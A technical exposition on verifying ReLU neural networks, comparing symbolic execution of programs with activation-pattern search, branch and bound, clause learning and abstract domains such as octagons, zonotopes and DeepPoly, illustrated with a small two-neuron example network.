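Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. At each conditional branch, the tool follows both outcomes. For each outcome, it adds the branch condition or its negation to the path condition, a list of constraints on the inputs. An SMT solver checks whether any input satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the path is infeasible and the tool abandons it.

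Suppose the division program from the first section starts with the symbols A and B in place of a and b. The loop test r ≥ b becomes A ≥ B. If it fails, the loop body never runs, q stays at 0 and r at A, and the final test becomes 2A ≥ B. Two paths therefore skip the loop:

- If A < B and 2A ≥ B, the program returns 1.
- If A < B and 2A < B, the program returns 0.

On the path that returns 1, the postcondition is |A − B| ≤ B/2, which follows from the path condition. A run that goes through the loop exactly k times satisfies kB ≤ A < (k + 1)B. On such a path q is a known number, so the product q·b, which is nonlinear in the program as a whole, becomes a linear term such as 2B or 3B.

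Each path is easy to check, but there are two for every k. The tool has to stop at some depth, so its results don't cover longer runs. Loop-free programs have a similar problem, which programmers call path explosion, because n tests in a row can produce 2^n paths.

### The same procedure on a network

The two-neuron network from the first section looks like this as a program:

```
z1 := x1 + x2
if z1 > 0:  h1 := z1  else:  h1 := 0
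z2 := x1 − x2
if z2 > 0:  h2 := z2  else:  h2 := 0
y := h1 + h2
```

Symbolic execution finds four paths, which are the four activation patterns of the previous section. Their outputs are 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0. The allowed inputs form a square, and each pre-activation is zero along one diagonal, so each pattern occupies one triangle. On each triangle y is linear and therefore reaches its maximum at a corner. The overall maximum is 2, at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

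The same reasoning works for deeper networks. Let D1 be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and let D2 do the same for the second layer. For a fixed pattern, a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + c1) + c2) + c3.

All the matrices are constants, so this is a single affine function of x. The pre-activations are also affine in x, so requiring each to have the sign the activation pattern specifies gives one linear inequality per neuron, and together these inequalities are the path condition.

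Adding the neuron h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) to the example shows what a second layer changes. Its pre-activation depends on the triangle:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Pre-activation of h3 | Possible phases of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 − 1 | on or off |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 | on or off |
| off | on | x1 − x2 − 1 | on or off |
| off | off | −1 | off |

Only seven of the eight conceivable patterns occur. The eighth, "off, off, on", is an infeasible path, which a linear program can detect. The boundary where h3 switches bends wherever it crosses a diagonal.

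### How many patterns occur

A network with m ReLUs has 2^m patterns on paper. The number that occur in a single layer depends on the number of inputs, as the previous section showed for lines in a plane. With d inputs, each neuron switches phase along a flat surface of dimension d − 1, a hyperplane. The existing hyperplanes cut a new one into pieces, and each piece splits one region into two. If R(n, d) is the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can create, then

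R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

and the solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, i) for i from 0 to d. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs this gives

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, patterns on paper. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^n and the formula excludes nothing.

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the first section, uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The count for 50 neurons and five inputs therefore applies to the first layer. Within one region of that layer, the second-layer pre-activations are affine functions of the inputs, so the same count applies to the second layer, and likewise to each later one. Multiplying over six layers gives an upper limit of about 1.8 × 10^38 patterns per network, which is far below 2^300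 (about 2 × 10^90) but still much too large to enumerate.

Real networks appear to stay well below such limits. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of small networks trained on handwritten digits. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2^60, or about 10^18, conceivable activation patterns. These measurements cover only two-dimensional slices, but in Hanin and Rolnick's theoretical bound for randomly initialised networks, the number of input dimensions is the exponent, so the whole space of 784-pixel images can still contain a vast number of regions.

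### Splitting only where the bounds fail

A verifier rarely needs to visit every region that occurs. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes the usual form of branch and bound, in which each split creates two branches, one with a chosen ReLU active and the other with it inactive. Once the bounds prove the property for a branch, the verifier closes that branch without checking its activation patterns one by one.

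To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network, the tool starts from the linear bound of 3 and splits on the first ReLU:

1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2. Interval bounds give h2 ≤ 2, so this branch closes at once, although the second ReLU could still be on or off.
2. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. The linear bound on h2 is still (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. The tool has to split again.
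   - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
   - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

Three leaves cover four activation patterns. The amount of work also depends on the property, because the initial bound would have been enough to prove y ≤ 3 without any split.

Many neurons never need splitting because the bounds on their pre-activations already determine their phase. If the precondition limits x1 to [0.5, 1] and x2 to [−0.25, 0.25], both pre-activations lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Both ReLUs are then stable, the network computes y = 2·x1 on the whole region, and the verifier doesn't need to search. With k unstable neurons, at most 2^k patterns remain. Fewer neurons tend to be unstable when the radius is small, which is one reason local robustness is easier to prove for a small radius.

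The number of unstable neurons depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. A ReLU whose pre-activation z lies in [1, 3] is stable and returns z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark made with Relusplitter, a tool that converts networks into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons to make them harder to verify. The number of paths in a program also depends on how it is written, since a programmer can add redundant tests without changing any result.

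A general-purpose solver can also do the splitting. Sälzer and Lange describe the translation into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a pre-activation z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, it introduces a variable s and a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

h − s = z,  h ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,  h ≤ u(1 − b),  s ≤ −l·b.

If b = 0, then s = 0, so h = z and the ReLU is on. If b = 1, then h = 0 and the ReLU is off. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the linear relaxation from the first section, with the same upper line. The encoding needs finite bounds l and u, which are guaranteed to exist only if the precondition bounds every input.

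Results from VNN-COMP 2026 roughly indicate how much the search contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looked for counterexamples and computed linear bounds but never split. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN also uses other methods to tighten its bounds.

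### Differences between patterns and paths

A program path skips the statements under a failed test, so a bug in them cannot affect the result. A network computes every neuron's weighted sum for every input, and a ReLU that is off passes a zero to the next layer. All of a network's activation patterns therefore have the same length, and a verifier can split on the neurons in any order. Symbolic execution has to follow the order of the program because the outcome of one test can determine which tests come next.

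The tests also involve more variables. In a digit classifier with fully connected layers, even the inequalities for later layers usually involve all the pixels, because every path condition is written in terms of the original inputs.

A program's result can change abruptly between neighbouring paths. With b = 10, the division program returns 0 for a = 4 and 1 for a = 5. In a ReLU network, the formulas for neighbouring patterns give the same value where the patterns meet, as 2·x1 and x1 + x2 do on the diagonal x1 = x2. Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, such as typing > for ≥, so testers deliberately choose inputs there. That mistake would change nothing in a ReLU, because both branches return 0 at z = 0.

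Finally, a programmer wrote the test 2·r ≥ b to round up, and anyone reading a path through it can work out why. But training sets the boundaries between a network's activation patterns, and a pattern need not match any case a person had in mind. A later section discusses attempts to use these patterns as invariants.

### Following the path of one image

Gopinath and colleagues name three obstacles to symbolic execution of networks, which are the lack of explicit branches, highly nonlinear functions that solvers handle poorly, and the size of the networks. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey, describes these as obstacles for other machine learning models too. Writing ReLUs as if-statements supplies the branches, and fixing a path makes the functions linear. Gopinath and colleagues' tool, DeepCheck, deals with size by following only the path that one given image takes.

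DeepCheck searches for a one-pixel change that alters an image's label. It treats that pixel as unknown and keeps the other 783 at their original values. Each ReLU then imposes an inequality in one unknown, so the path condition is an interval of brightness values. An SMT solver checks whether any value in the interval produces a different label.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons, using one image of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that worked. The images of 2, 3 and 6 had exactly one, and the image of 7 had 47. For changes to two pixels, the tool first ranked all the pixels by their influence on the output. Because the output is linear along the path, each pixel's coefficient gives its influence. The tool then found a successful change in nine of the ten images after trying at most six pairs for each.

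These searches find counterexamples but prove nothing about other patterns. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.5, 0) switches both ReLUs on. Treating x2 as unknown gives the path condition −0.5 < x2 < 0.5, and y equals 1 throughout that interval. At x2 = 1, the first ReLU is on, the second is off, and y is 1.5, which violates the property y ≤ 1.2. A search limited to the original path would miss this violation. The evidence also comes from one small network and ten images. Gopinath and colleagues report that even a path condition with one unknown can be hard for an SMT solver to handle, because the formula is so long.

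Concolic testing, named from "concrete" and "symbolic", finds inputs that follow other paths. The tool runs the program on an actual input, picks a new goal such as reversing one branch condition, and solves for an input that achieves it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the same alternation works for networks. Starting from (0.5, 0), a tool could look for an input that keeps the first ReLU on and switches the second off. The constraints x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 have solutions such as (0, 0.5), which becomes the next test input.

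### Neuron coverage

Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests execute. If no test executes a statement, the tests cannot reveal an error in it. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

In the two-neuron network, a single input, (0.5, 0), achieves full neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 because it switches on both ReLUs. Adding (−0.5, 0), which switches both off, also covers both outcomes of each if-statement. The outputs are 1 and 0, so both tests satisfy the property y ≤ 1.5, but they miss its failure at (1, 0), which has the same activation pattern as (0.5, 0). Requiring a test for every pattern would not solve this problem, and a large network would have far too many patterns to test.

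Neuron coverage has also done poorly in experiments. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests generated for higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Code coverage at least identifies code that has never run, but neuron coverage cannot do the same for a network because every neuron runs on every input.

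### Enumerating the regions

Some verifiers do follow every pattern that occurs, but they handle whole sets of inputs together. nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University, uses star sets, which describe a set of values as an affine image of a region bounded by linear inequalities. An affine layer maps a star set exactly to another star set. At a ReLU, the tool splits the set in two if it contains both positive and negative pre-activations, and otherwise applies the single phase that occurs. Infeasible patterns never arise because the tool follows only nonempty sets. nnenum also uses approximations to avoid splits that aren't needed to verify the property.

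When a property fails, exact enumeration can describe all the counterexamples instead of just one. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, has this feature. For the property y ≤ 1.5 in the two-neuron network, the counterexamples are the inputs with x1 > 0.75 in the "on, on" triangle, x1 + x2 > 1.5 in the "on, off" triangle, and x1 − x2 > 1.5 in the "off, on" triangle.

nnenum's performance drops as the number of regions grows. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) compares several verifiers on the same problems. nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On a set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and at least 17,000 neurons, it solved 68 of 203, while α,β-CROWN solved 190. At VNN-COMP 2026, nnenum came eleventh of thirteen, although it entered only about half of the benchmarks.

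### Learning from closed branches

Much of SMT solvers' speed on program verification problems comes from conflict-driven clause learning. When choices lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which ones were responsible and records a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Suppose a tool has set neuron A on, B on and C off, and finds that no violation is possible. If the settings of B and C alone are responsible, it records "B is off or C is on". Later, with A off and B on, it can switch C on immediately. Plain branch and bound would examine the case with C off again.

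Reluplex and Planet, the earliest SMT-based network verifiers, moved the splits into the arithmetic part of the solver. Duong and colleagues argue that this sacrificed clause learning, and they built NeuralSAT to restore it. The tool represents each neuron's phase by a true-or-false variable and uses bound propagation and linear programming to check each combination. They illustrate it on a network with −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2:

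s = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)

t = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = −s + t − 1

The property is y ≤ 0, so the tool looks for an input with y > 0.

1. The initial bound is y ≤ 1, which leaves the question open.
2. The tool switches t off. Then y = −s − 1 ≤ −1, which contradicts y > 0, so it records the clause "t is on".
3. With t on, x1 + x2 > 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive, and the pre-activation of s is then greater than 0.5. The tool concludes that s is on without a split.
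4. With both on, y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3 ≤ −0.5. This is another contradiction, and no alternatives remain, so the property holds.

Two cases cover all four conceivable patterns, partly because fixing t also settled s. The clause saves no more work here than ordinary branch and bound would, because the example is too small for a combination to recur.

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 60 harder problems, chosen by removing any that α,β-CROWN or another leading tool, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58, and a version that never restarted its search solved 38. A restart discards the current choices but keeps the learned clauses, so the 20 extra solved problems suggest that the clauses were useful. But both versions learned clauses, and the researchers did not test one that restarted without them. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems without clause learning.

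As further evidence, Duong and colleagues cite the number of patterns that a clause excludes. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause mentioned 16 neurons and so ruled out 2^62,448 patterns. That is only one in 65,536 (2^16) of all conceivable patterns, the same share that branch and bound eliminates by closing a branch after 16 splits. Many of the excluded patterns would never occur for any input.

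Clause learning also starts with less information for a network than for a program. The formula for a program usually contains clauses that link its tests, for example because one test is only reached if another succeeds. NeuralSAT's initial clauses state only that each neuron is either on or off. This is always true and implies nothing about any other neuron, so NeuralSAT has to learn all the useful clauses during the search.

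NeuralSAT finished fourth at VNN-COMP 2026. It proved 1,639 properties, more than any tool except α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. α,β-CROWN now includes a related technique, BICCOS, which turns closed branches into linear constraints. These constraints tighten the bounds in other parts of the search, whereas a learned clause only fixes the phases of neurons.

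## Why do wide, dense layers make precise abstraction expensive?

Branch and bound needs fewer splits when its bounds are tight. More precise abstract domains can give tighter bounds, but they take more memory and time. Program analysers can use precise domains because most program variables interact with only a few others. In a dense layer, every neuron interacts with the whole previous layer. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) consider the classical relational domains unsuitable for networks for this kind of structural reason, and describe the domains that researchers built instead.

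### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

Intervals are the cheapest classical domain. For n variables the analyser stores 2n numbers, and its memory and time grow in proportion to n.

Octagons add constraints on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In two dimensions they describe shapes with at most eight edges. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, stores the constraints on n variables in a 2n × 2n matrix, with one row and column for each variable x and another for −x, so memory grows with n². Constraints can together imply others. For example, x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 3 imply x − z ≤ 5. To find the tightest implied constraints, the analyser treats the constraints as distances in a graph and runs a shortest-path algorithm, which takes time proportional to n³.

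Octagons can't express the relation a = 3q + r from the division program, because it involves three variables and a coefficient of 3. Polyhedra can, but they need much more memory, which Miné says grows exponentially with the number of variables in practice. One reason is that standard algorithms store a polyhedron's corners as well as its faces, and a box over 20 variables has 40 faces but 2^20 corners, about a million.

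The octagon domain can prove the output bound y ≤ 2.5 without splitting on the two-neuron network from the first section, where z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Octagon constraints have at most two variables, so they cannot express z1 = x1 + x2. But z1 − x2 and z2 + x2 both equal x1, so an octagon can include z1 − x2 ≤ 1 and z2 + x2 ≤ 1. Adding these gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2, whereas intervals give only z1 + z2 ≤ 4. The output y is z1 + z2, z1, z2 or 0, depending on which ReLUs are on, and each of these is at most 2.

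### Small groups of variables in Astrée

Astrée is a static analyser for safety-critical C programs, such as flight-control software. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes how it avoids the computation that one large octagon would require. Before the analysis starts, Astrée creates a pack of variables for each block of code between curly braces. The pack contains the variables that appear in the block's linear assignments and tests, and each pack gets its own octagon.

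The developers' main program had about 75,000 lines after preprocessing and more than 21,000 variables. A single octagon over 21,000 variables would need 42,000² entries, or about 1.8 billion. For a program of that size, Astrée created 2,600 packs averaging four variables each. If every pack had exactly four, the packs would need 2,600 × 8² = 166,400 entries in total.

Only 400 of the 2,600 packs improved the result, so the developers could run a full analysis at night and use only the helpful packs the next day. On their largest program, this cut memory from 550 to 150 megabytes and running time from 100 minutes to 40. Larger packs did not make the analysis of these programs more precise.

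Astrée also groups true-or-false variables, using decision trees whose size can double with each added variable. Performance was very bad when the groups contained up to 36 of these variables. The developers set a limit of three per group, which still gave precise results.

### Dense layers and convolutions

Astrée's packing rule fails on a dense layer because each assignment uses every neuron of the previous layer. For an MNIST network with a first layer of 100 neurons, the pack would contain all 784 inputs and 100 neurons. Its octagon would have about 3.1 million entries, which a laptop can store. Imprecision is a greater problem than storage at this size. Singh, Laurel and colleagues report that octagons are as imprecise as intervals on a network's affine assignments but require more computation.

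Suppose, for example, that 784 inputs lie in [−1, 1] and a neuron z1 adds them all with weight 0.05. A second neuron, z2, uses weight 0.05 for the first half and −0.05 for the second half. Each sum lies between −39.2 and 39.2, so interval analysis gives z1 + z2 ≤ 78.4. The true maximum is 39.2, because the second half of the inputs cancels when z1 and z2 are added.

In the two-neuron network, the octagon captured this kind of cancellation through the shared input x2. The same method can be applied here with an input x from the second half. The maximum of both z1 − x and z2 + x is 40.1, so adding the two bounds gives z1 + z2 ≤ 80.2, which is worse than the interval bound. A single input accounts for only 1/784 of each sum here, compared with half in the small network.

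An analyser could instead add the two rows of weights first and then insert the ranges, which gives 39.2 exactly. It would have to repeat this for every pair of neurons. With n neurons in each layer, there are about n²/2 pairs and each pair takes n additions, so the work grows as n³.

Memory becomes the main problem in larger networks. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, begins with a convolution that turns a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264 values. Storing an interval for each value takes about 6.4 million numbers. An octagon over the same values needs a matrix with 6,422,528² entries, which is about 4 × 10^13, or 165 terabytes at four bytes each. Miné's matrix contains each constraint twice, so an analyser could save half of that.

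A convolution provides some groups. Each value in this first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 inputs, and the 64 values at one position share the same patch. A pack for each position would therefore have 27 + 64 = 91 variables. The 50,176 packs would need about 1.7 billion entries, or 6.6 gigabytes, which is feasible. But each value in the second convolution depends on 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 values of the first, so packs for that layer would need about 330 gigabytes. The network's last three layers are dense, so each value in them depends on every value in the layer before.

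### Zonotopes

The domains designed for networks handle weighted sums exactly, however many terms they have, and lose precision only at the activation functions. The zonotope domain does this by describing each neuron with an expression

α0 + α1·ε1 + … + αr·εr,

in which each ε is a noise symbol that can take any value between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share noise symbols, which records how their values depend on each other. Adding two neurons adds their coefficients, so opposite terms cancel. In the example with 784 inputs, the expressions for z1 and z2 add up to one with a maximum of exactly 39.2.

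An unstable ReLU requires an approximation. DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. If the pre-activation z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, let

ω = u/(u − l) and μ = −l·u/(u − l).

The upper line, ωz + μ, is the one from the first section. The lower line is ωz, which lies below the ReLU because ω is between 0 and 1. The middle of the strip is ωz + μ/2, and the distance to each edge is μ/2. DeepZ therefore represents the output as

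ωz + μ/2 + (μ/2)·ε,

where ε is a new noise symbol.

In the two-neuron network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. Both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so ω = 1/2 and μ = 1. The rule gives:

h1 = (ε1 + ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2

h2 = (ε1 − ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2

y = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2

So y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4 because ε2 cancels. The lower bound is looser than the interval bound of 0 because the strip extends below zero and the zonotope does not encode the fact that a ReLU output cannot be negative. A tool can compute bounds with both methods and keep the tighter one on each side.

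Precision also depends on which expression the verifier bounds. Singh, Laurel and colleagues give an example with the same two hidden neurons and two outputs, o0 = h1 + h2 + 0.5 and o1 = 2·h1 − h2 − 1. The property to prove is o0 > o1 for inputs in [0, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7]. The zonotope bounds for the outputs are [0.56, 2.05] and [−1.05, 1.64], which overlap and so don't prove the property. Subtracting the two expressions before computing the bounds gives o0 − o1 ≥ 0.11, which does prove it.

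The amount of computation depends on the number of noise symbols. A layer of n neurons with r symbols has about n·r coefficients, and the analysis multiplies them by the weight matrix of each dense layer they pass through. Each unstable ReLU adds another symbol, so the expressions get longer as the analysis moves through the network.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly, the domain that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each neuron numeric lower and upper bounds, plus lower and upper linear expressions in earlier neurons. Another group had developed essentially the same method in 2018 under the name CROWN. The two linear expressions no longer need to be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is again ωz + μ. The lower expression is whichever of 0 and z leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 0 if −l is greater than u and z if u is greater than −l.

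DeepPoly bounds a neuron by working backwards through the layers, which is called back-substitution. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper expression, and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower expression. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their ranges. The calculation y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 in the first section was a back-substitution through one layer. With 0 as the lower expression for both ReLUs, DeepPoly also gives y ≥ 0, so its range for y is [0, 3].

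In the two-neuron network, −l and u are equal for z2, so the lower expressions 0 and z2 for h2 leave the same area, but they give different bounds on h1 − h2. With 0, back-substitution gives h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and the bound of 2 is exact. With z2, it gives an upper bound of −x1/2 + 1.5·x2 + 1, which can reach 3. Any lower line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds, which it can do by adjusting these slopes.

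Back-substitution takes more computation than any other part of the analysis. Taking one neuron's expression back through a dense layer of width n requires about n² multiplications, so doing this for all n neurons in a layer requires about n³. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, bounding every layer takes 45 products of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, or 45 billion multiplications for the upper bounds alone. Running the network once takes 10 million. Some implementations stop the substitution after a few layers, which saves time but loosens the bounds.

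These costs grow polynomially, unlike the worst-case cost of polyhedra. DeepPoly keeps its cost polynomial by limiting each neuron to a fixed number of constraints. A constraint can involve a whole layer, but the domain does not track relations between every pair of neurons.

### One pass through the layers

An analyser for programs must also handle loops. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* reports that Astrée analyses flight software with loops that run for billions of iterations. Astrée therefore computes loop invariants, as in the division example. Such an analysis settles on an abstract shape called a fixpoint.

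To find a fixpoint, the analyser must widen, merge the shapes from different branches, and test whether one shape contains another. Astrée's widening raises a growing bound to the next value on a preset list rather than jumping straight to infinity. If a loop contains two linked assignments such as X := Y + γ and Y := α·X + δ, each jump in Y can push X past its own bound, which then pushes Y up again, until the analyser has no finite bound for either. The developers reduced this problem by postponing widening while variables were still settling down.

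Analysing a feedforward network requires no widening or fixpoint, because the analyser applies one rule to each layer and then moves on. Designers can therefore use abstract domains that would make loops harder to analyse. For example, the intersection of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope, and DeepPoly has the same drawback. Neither domain has a single best rule for an unstable ReLU. These gaps matter again when a network controls a machine in a feedback loop and the property must hold for an unlimited number of steps.

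The fixed sequence of layers also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at applying the same arithmetic to large arrays. The main steps of the zonotope and DeepPoly analyses are matrix multiplications, and the analyser can apply the ReLU rule to all neurons in a layer at once.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, extend this with a tool called Scepter. It uses the fact that the network's architecture alone determines which coefficients in the expressions can be non-zero. If two successive convolutions each read windows of three values, only five coefficients can be non-zero when an output is expressed in terms of the original inputs, whatever the weights. Scepter works out these patterns once and generates a GPU program that it can reuse for other weights and input regions.

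Dense layers still need a lot of memory because their coefficients have no such gaps. VGG16's first dense layer has 4,096 neurons. Expressing each of them in terms of the first convolution's 3,211,264 outputs takes about 1.3 × 10^10 coefficients, or 53 gigabytes at four bytes each, for the upper bounds alone. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues completed a DeepPoly analysis of VGG16 with Scepter, which reduces memory use by processing the neurons in groups. The other DeepPoly tools in their comparison completed networks of at most about 968,000 neurons, while VGG16 has 13.6 million. The resulting bounds for VGG16 are sound, but such bounds can still be too loose to prove a property.

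### The limits of relaxing one neuron at a time

More computing power can't remove the error that comes from treating each ReLU separately. The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a criterion that confirms this, though the paper applies it to a function that rounds and clips numbers. If a convex polygon contains a function's graph and all its corners lie on that graph, no smaller convex set contains the graph.

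A verifier can keep the full triangle for every ReLU and use linear programming to find the tightest bound the triangles allow. In the two-neuron network this still gives y ≤ 3, because the upper edge of each triangle is the line that produced this bound in the first section. No method that handles each pre-activation's range separately can prove y ≤ 2.5 for this network without splitting.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that many verifiers of the time were special cases of one framework, in which a convex relaxation replaces each activation separately. In experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time, they solved the tightest version exactly for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These solutions did little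 to close the gap between the robustness that relaxed verifiers could prove and the limits found by searching for counterexamples. The "barrier" is therefore partly an experimental finding, and its size depends on the network and its training.

Baader, Müller and colleagues proved a stricter limit in *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024). For some convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot find the exact output range for every input box, whichever ReLU network computes them. A simple example is the larger of two numbers, which can be computed as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). For inputs in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Another ReLU network for the same function may give a better bound for some boxes, but none gives an exact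 bound for all of them. For functions of one input, relaxations tighter than intervals do allow exact analysis of more functions.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of about 1/α points, separated by a distance of 2, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α.

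Despite these theorems, interval analysis can be precise for some networks. The same three researchers had shown in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error margin, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval bounds are correct to within that margin. The results are compatible because the network in the 2020 theorem can be chosen to suit the margin, while the specification in the three-point theorem can be chosen after the network is fixed. The 2020 theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training will find such a network.

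### Constraints on several neurons

A verifier can avoid the single-neuron limit by considering several ReLUs together. In the two-neuron network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners, h1 + h2 is 2, 2, 0 and 0. The linear expression (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 has the same four values. Because h1 + h2 is convex, the expression is an upper bound on the whole diamond:

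h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This bound is exact, but it depends on the constraint that z1 and z2 cannot both be 2. If the verifier had only the interval [−2, 2] for each, the pair (2, 2) would be possible, and considering the ReLUs together would give no better bound on h1 + h2 than the two triangles.

| Method | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes with the DeepZ rule | [−1, 3] |
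| DeepPoly | [0, 3] |
| Triangles and linear programming | [0, 3] |
| Both ReLUs together | [0, 2] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

kPoly, a method that Singh, Ganvir and colleagues published in 2019, applies this idea to groups of k neurons. It first bounds sums and differences of the pre-activations in each group, much like the constraints of an octagon. Then it computes the smallest convex shape that contains the group's possible inputs and outputs. The groups play a similar role to Astrée's packs, but nothing like a block of source code indicates which neurons belong together. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, so the verifier must choose among them. Computing the exact shape also becomes exponentially harder as k grows. PRIMA, a later method from many of the same researchers, approximates the shape with algorithms that run in polynomial time, and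 it can handle other activation functions too.

Another approach still treats one ReLU at a time but relates its output to the individual inputs of its weighted sum. In the two-neuron network, x1 is at most 1, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues developed this method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, which again makes dense layers difficult to handle. However, a verifier can add them only as needed, because an algorithm can find, in time proportional to the number of inputs, the inequality that a given point violates most.

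Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that convex relaxations are still incomplete when they group neurons, even if they handle any fixed number of neurons and layers as precisely as a convex shape allows. They showed that completeness can be restored either by rewriting the network with a polynomial number of additional ReLUs, which does not work for single-neuron relaxations, or by dividing the input region into convex parts.

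α,β-CROWN supplements its splitting with cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real execution satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 is an example, since at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 it excludes the spurious values h1 = h2 = 1.5. The method that adds such inequalities to bound propagation, GCP-CROWN, avoids the need to solve a full linear program for every bound.

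*CLIP-and-Verify*, a 2025 paper, uses linear constraints to discard parts of the input region that the verifier has already settled, and to improve the bounds on hidden neurons. The two-neuron network can illustrate the idea. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On that smaller region, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2]. The upper line for each ReLU is now 0.8z + 0.4, which gives

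y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

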